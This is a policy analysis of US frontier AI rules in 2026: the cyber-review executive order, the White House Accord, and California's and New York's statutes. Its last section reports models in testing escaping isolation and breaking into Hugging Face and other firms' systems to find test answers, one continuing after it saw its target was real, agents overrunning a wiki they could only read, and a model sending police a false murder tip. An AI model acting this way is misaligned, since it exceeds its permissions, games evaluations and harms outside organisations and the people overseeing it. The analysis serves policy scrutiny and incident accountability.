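Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with outside partners. In the White House Accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Neither document sets a penalty. The government has kept the detailed rules for its reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly which models the reviews cover or which companies take part.

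### What the order sets up

The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Most of its text, on the White House website, directs agencies to strengthen the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, which deals with developers, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework.

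The test is a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Unlike the EU's compute threshold, this test measures a dangerous ability directly, but developers can't work out the result in advance and have to ask the government.

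The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which get early access partly to protect critical infrastructure.

A trusted partner might be a bank that wants to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals can use the same model to exploit them. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to several banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have the model from 1 September, but "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so the developer would also comply with the order if it handed the model over on 28 September.

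Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. If the NSA discovered on the last day that a model could shut down a power grid, this section wouldn't prevent the developer from releasing it the next morning. The order doesn't say what a developer should do about such a finding. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes a request that the framework set clear expectations on this point.

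### What role NIST and CAISI keep

The order never mentions CAISI. Three agencies design the test and the framework, and they must consult the commerce secretary "through" the director of NIST. The first draft lacked even this reference to NIST, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). NIST is also not on the list of officials whom the NSA director consults when designating a model.

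This is a small role for the agency that houses the government's most experienced public testers of frontier models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, notes that five major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. It therefore argues that the order largely extends existing practice to more agencies and probably won't change much. A less welcome change for companies is that they could now face two separate reviews, CAISI's and a classified one.

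CAISI has kept a clearer role in writing guidance. In October 2026, it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for cases where an AI agent undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

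### How 90 days became 30

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. That draft, quoted in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), offered the government access for up to 90 days. Some of the companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI* (2026).

The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China overtake the United States. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. According to The Standard's *Who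 killed Trump's AI order*, Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. Trump told reporters the order "could've been a blocker".

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then revived the proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Trump signed it 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the 30-day limit and keeping the framework voluntary when some officials wanted it mandatory. The May draft already contained the clause against licensing, word for word, so the objectors mainly gained a shorter review from the delay.

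There are practical reasons for a short review. A company that takes part releases its model later than a competitor that doesn't. Frazier and Rozenshtein also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the number of models under review at any time would be:

models under review = models per month × months per review

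The government would have 2 × 3 = 6 models to examine at once with 90-day reviews, and two with 30-day reviews. If each model took the same amount of work, the shorter reviews would require the same testing capacity, but testers would hold fewer unreleased models and companies would wait less.

Thirty days is also close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The bigger weakness is that the order sets no minimum. Theo Bearman, an expert whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, says outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

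### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but companies had not seen the details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies at the briefing couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

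The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of its release by early December.

What the public knows comes mainly from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. According to their accounts in an earlier article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework has these features:

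- *Scope.* It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models.
- *Security.* The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits staff access and logs who uses it.
- *Reviewers.* Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is in charge.
- *Timing.* Officials encouraged companies to submit a version close to the one they plan to release.

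Because the scope is vague, much depends on informal contact with the government. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work for a developer whose staff speak to the White House every week, but it would be less helpful to a start-up that has trained its first very capable model.

The framework also has no process for public reporting of serious incidents. The EU's rules don't guarantee public reports either, but they require developers of the most advanced models to report such incidents to the regulator.

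The framework leaves out open models, so it doesn't cover leading Chinese systems. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Chinese companies have little reason to seek the American government's favour, and CAISI can test their open models anyway. The exclusion is harder to defend for American developers of open models, because a check before release matters most when a developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

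A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the large companies that have seen the rules, since the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Secrecy could also weaken the programme. Companies that missed the briefing may decline to volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

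### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Accord is one page long and, unlike the framework, public. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Meta joined even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

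| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and fix any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems |

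Suppose a company's first layer is monitoring software meant to raise an alarm whenever a model in training tries to reach the internet. The internal team might test it by staging an escape attempt, and the auditor might repeat the test without warning. If the alarm failed, the board committee would have to make sure someone repaired it.

The Accord is broader than the order. It mentions biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and its controls apply during training, so they should also cover models a company never releases. The passage on hacking followed incidents that summer in which models broke into other organisations' systems.

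Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had committed to them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also accepted similar commitments by signing the EU's Code, so the Accord probably adds less for them than for Meta.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Its job is to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and public interest groups, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

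Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

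The schedule is tight. The minimum standards might not exist until the day of the meeting. A company that starts looking for an auditor after the meeting has four weeks, including the holidays, to hire one, and few evaluators are qualified. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board's review. That first review can show whether the company has appointed the right people, but probably not whether its controls work.

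### What "voluntary" means in practice

A developer that never offers its model for government review breaks no rule. The NSA might guess that the model is above the threshold, but the public could not know, because the threshold is secret and there is no public list of participants. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked from a government server would need some other legal basis to sue.

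A company's own staff, auditor and directors are best placed to notice if it breaks a promise under the Accord. Under the four layers, the auditor reports its findings to the board, not to the government or the public. If the board ignored them, outsiders might learn of it only from a whistleblower or after an accident. The task force could ask questions, but the Accord gives it no power to demand documents. Trump has described the agreement as "morally binding". In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents and fine a company that refuses.

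The government has other ways to pressure companies. Section 3(c) rules out licensing only under that section, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the controls applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

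*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Companies will consider both cases when deciding whether to volunteer for a review. The review may be formally optional, but a developer that refuses it risks annoying a government that can cut off its foreign customers overnight.

This helps explain why critics attack the order from opposite sides. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Both could be right, because the order gives the public no assurance that anyone will check a dangerous model, while companies face pressure without clear limits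 or a right of appeal.

### How much needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, as it does for CAISI's private tests, and a list of the hacking skills that most worry the NSA would interest the country's enemies. But these reasons don't justify hiding how a company applies for review, how the government protects the company's model or who can become a trusted partner.

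The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered. The public also has no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can on a federal standard. Foreign developers may face objections from their own governments if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA shares the work of designing the test with the Treasury and CISA, but all three belong to the same administration, and none has to explain its decisions publicly.

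The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital could check whether it qualifies. These changes would slow the process a little but allow outside checks without revealing the test questions.

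Neither change would widen the review beyond cybersecurity. Rosen and O'Brien call for it to also cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks, models that can speed up AI research, and models that companies keep for internal use. The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so that period has no obvious starting point for a model that its developer never intends to release.

### The case for self-policing

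Trump mainly argues that the United States is ahead of China and that rules could make it lose that lead. On the day of the signing, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that companies understood they had to do it. Companies do have some reason to police themselves, since a serious accident could drive away customers and lead to much stricter laws. They also know their own systems better than any official. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

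Speed is another advantage. If the companies keep to the December schedule, all four layers will exist about four months after the signing, whereas drafting the EU's Code of Practice alone took nine months. The Accord also says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

However, the argument holds only if a company's interests are close enough to the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubts that this is a safe assumption and expects the consequences of hacking incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. A company that delays a launch to repair its controls bears the whole loss from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who may never use its products.

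External audits are meant to make self-policing more credible, but the companies choose the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors have to follow common standards and answer to a regulator. Under the Accord, one company could hire an evaluator that spends months trying to defeat its controls, while another hires a firm that reads its policies and interviews a few managers. Both could say they had passed an independent audit.

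The six companies have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices, which could narrow such differences. They would then write the standards for their own audits, and the strictest company would need the others' consent to raise those standards.

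## Does any American statute bind frontier developers?

State laws bind frontier developers, but no federal statute does. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety procedures, follow them and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. A bipartisan draft bill would create federal duties and block state laws on AI development for three years.

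### Which companies the laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copy much of California's wording.

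The two texts, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on the New York State Senate's website, define the companies they cover in the same way. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

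Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clause in each law mentions only large developers. A start-up with billions from investors and hardly any revenue could therefore train a very large model and fail to report an incident without facing the fine.

### What a large developer must publish

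A large developer must write a *frontier AI framework*, put it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

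The company must also publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain why.

Both laws make a company's own promises enforceable, but neither sets a safety standard or requires outside testing. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether every model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, the attorney general can sue. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise less. To limit this, New York's law requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail".

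The laws also define danger more narrowly than the EU does. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition omits harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine.

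California and New York go further than the EU on internal use of models, because the EU's duties may not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research. Both states require large developers to send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York must approve any change.

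### When a developer must report an incident

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the limit will be 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

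If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU's Code gives the developer five days to report the theft. Neither state would require a report at that point, because both count theft of the weights or loss of control of a model as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Both states require a report when a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

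The reports are exempt from public records laws, but California must publish an anonymised annual summary from January 2027, and New York must do the same from January 2028.

California also protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job includes addressing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Other staff, such as an engineer who found a problem in another team's model, would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

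### The state laws beside the EU's

| | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, and the Commission can designate smaller models | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties |
| Testing | Compulsory, with state-of-the-art methods | Developer describes and follows its own approach | Developer describes in detail and follows its own approach |
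| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office under the Code; public summary only if necessary | Published | Published |
| Security | Must be adequate | Developer describes its practices | Developer describes its practices |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
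| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator |
| Duties apply from | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU could fine a company with $40 billion in annual revenue more than $1 billion. A state fine of $1 million is much smaller, and such a company takes in that amount in about 13 minutes. But a state could sue over several violations at once, and a company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

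The EU's AI Office can test a model and order its withdrawal. The US state laws provide for neither, so state officials depend on published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers and whatever they can obtain in a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act comes slightly closer to supervision. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners and pay its running costs. The office will publish a list of registered developers, and it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without registering, but the penalty is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

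Both states can also accept a federal law, or even a federal guidance document, in place of their own incident-reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose the federal standard and then ignored it would break state law. CAISI's guidance, which is otherwise voluntary, could gain legal force this way.

### Which models pass 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kaplan's disclosure raises doubts about how much these laws cover.

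It would be easy to conclude that most Claude models are outside both laws, but that depends on what Anthropic counted. The statutes use the same formula:

compute = original training run + later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, so the model is not covered. If the developer later uses another 10^25 to improve the model, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the new version is covered, even though no single run reached the threshold.

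Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure as Kaplan, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes it as the compute for a *single training run*. If he meant that literally, some models just under the threshold could exceed it under the legal count. Models far below it are almost certainly outside the laws either way. A model with a total of 3 × 10^25 would need more than three times as much compute to qualify, but the EU would already presume that it posed systemic risk.

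The state laws also seem to count less compute than the EU does. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate private training data, which the state laws don't mention. A company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model probably doesn't become a frontier developer under the state laws, because the definition is based on the compute the company itself used.

Outsiders can't tell whether any particular model is covered, because neither statute requires developers to disclose their training compute. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to report it to the Commission once they pass the threshold. New York's list will at least show which companies accept that they are covered.

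California's whistleblower rules can also apply to models below the threshold. If a company is a frontier developer because of one model, an employee could be protected for reporting dangers from any general-purpose model, although the company would not have to publish anything about the smaller ones.

### Would another threshold work better?

McCandlish wants a lower compute threshold. He said that Anthropic regarded 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that relying on 10^26 had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. He also thinks the change could affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. His evidence is more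 persuasive because companies rarely ask for rules that would cover more of their own products.

A lower threshold would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier, which is already a problem in the EU. The revenue test would limit this problem, since the main duties would still apply only to large companies.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure for voluntary limits on AI development: *pretraining loss*, or how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

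| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after the stage this loss measures. The state laws' formula counts reinforcement learning, so compute is the better measure here, although it still misses improvements in efficiency. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including capability tests and outside auditors who work inside the company.

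By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour a threshold based on compute over one based on test scores. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, but in California the legislature would have to do it.

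### California's plans for stricter rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and gives the state information to check them. The report also recommends that California expand its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. It counts Illinois as the third state with a frontier AI law.

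So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Newsom seems to agree, because in November he proposed that the state set minimum safety standards and that independent organisations check compliance throughout training and use. California could also limit the use of AI to build its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom had recently signed two bills that prepare for independent checks, one on verifiers and one on a register of AI auditors.

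One California proposal would let officials shut down a model in an emergency. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, and the state would have to use the mildest measure that worked. None of this is binding until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

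### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state regulation of AI, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul nevertheless signed the RAISE Act that month, Illinois passed its own law in 2026, and California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November.

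A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override one by passing a federal law (*pre-emption*), and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law, but there is little federal law for it to conflict with. Trump's review of frontier models is voluntary, so a developer can take part and still obey SB 53. To challenge it, the Justice Department would probably need a constitutional argument, for instance that California is burdening trade across the country or forcing companies to speak.

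Congress has the clearer power. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act with four other House members from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism.

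In return, large developers would have national duties to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to third-party audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies that broke the rules could face fines and court orders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft covers whistleblowers and independent verification organisations.

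The compulsory audits would go beyond what SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require. But the pre-emption clause could also block California's November proposals, which the state is considering and which include the shutdown power. Three years is a long time when a frontier model can be out of date in months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes broad pre-emption, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

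*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, explains that the sponsors released the text for comment before formally introducing it. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped persuade Trahan.

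The House science committee's more modest bill would write CAISI into law but leave its tests voluntary. Keeping the tests voluntary probably makes the bill easier to pass and less useful against a developer that doesn't want to cooperate.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves the chances of federal duties but probably not of pre-emption. Trump would still have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto, and he has pushed for fewer state rules and a voluntary federal system. A compromise might exchange audits for some limit on state laws, as the June draft does, but Democrats will have less reason to accept a three-year block on them once they control the agenda.

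## What did the containment failures of 2026 show about each regime?

In 2026, models under test at several leading AI companies broke into the real systems of other organisations. Much of what the authorities learned came from the companies, and probably no law required most of their reports. EU law may not apply to a model that its developer never releases. California's law can apply to such a model, but it requires a report only when harm reaches a level that these incidents probably did not reach.

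### What happened

The most serious case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network.

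Anthropic responded by searching records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later search raised the count to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

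Axios reported in August that Meta had also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

Two other cases did less damage. In May and June, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki about programming, which they were only permitted to read, and left about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

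| Incident | Developer knew | Authorities knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, from 10 July | 20 July, after missing earlier signs | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; the Commission by 21 July, from OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Claude models at three organisations, from April | 24 July | The Commission by 30 July, from Anthropic | 30 July, from Anthropic |
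| OpenAI agents on the German wiki, May and June | Weeks before 5 September | The Commission by 7 September, from OpenAI | Shortly before 5 September, from outside researchers |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 28 September | The police on 7 October, from Anthropic | By 9 October, from the police and then Anthropic |

### How the developers found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement, and its staff took another day to connect the two.

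In late May, a team inside OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. This matters for any reporting deadline that starts when a developer "knows" something, because one team can know it while the people responsible for reporting do not.

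The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. Without that announcement, those organisations might still not know.

The false tip took 72 days to discover and another nine to report to the police. Anthropic's search in July probably missed it because it covered only cybersecurity tests. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The department also announced the incident before Anthropic's report came out, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A legal deadline would have done little to shorten most of this delay, because such deadlines normally start only when the developer discovers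 or suspects the problem.

### A poor test of prevention

The incidents are better evidence of who learns of an accident than of which regime prevents one. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice and had testing agreements with CAISI, so there are no similar companies under only one regime to compare them with. All the incidents in the table also happened before the AI Office gained its formal powers on 2 August.

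The number of known cases is also misleading. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching for them, and a company that never searches has nothing to disclose. A company that reports four incidents may therefore have better monitoring than one that reports none.

Both regimes also encourage the kind of test that went wrong, because the Code and CAISI's agreements give testers access to models with reduced safeguards. Government tests carry the same risk. The Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported that an agent in the British institute's tests had tried to persuade real people to run malicious code. More testing without better isolation will probably lead to more such accidents.

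### Was a report due under EU law?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the main model was unreleased and the test was internal. This is a serious gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

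The Commission reads the law more broadly. An official said it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, predicts that this reading will lead to legal disputes. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission some support. The attack did hit a working company's servers, but OpenAI could reply that it never planned a real-world test.

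The Commission may have a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) said no model planned for upcoming release was involved in the attack, which suggests GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If it was available in the EU at the time, the exemption for unreleased models should not apply, though OpenAI could still argue that the model's own part in the attack was not serious enough to report.

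Anthropic's cases raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether a developer must report an accident that happened before a model's release but was discovered afterwards. The earliest case dates from April, but the company found all three only in late July, when customers were already using at least one of the models, Mythos 5.

If the duty did apply, the companies would have had five days to tell the Commission, the Code's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July, and it seems to have told the Commission in time. Anthropic's deadline would have been 29 July. Commission officials have said only that they heard before the company's announcement on 30 July, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have met it.

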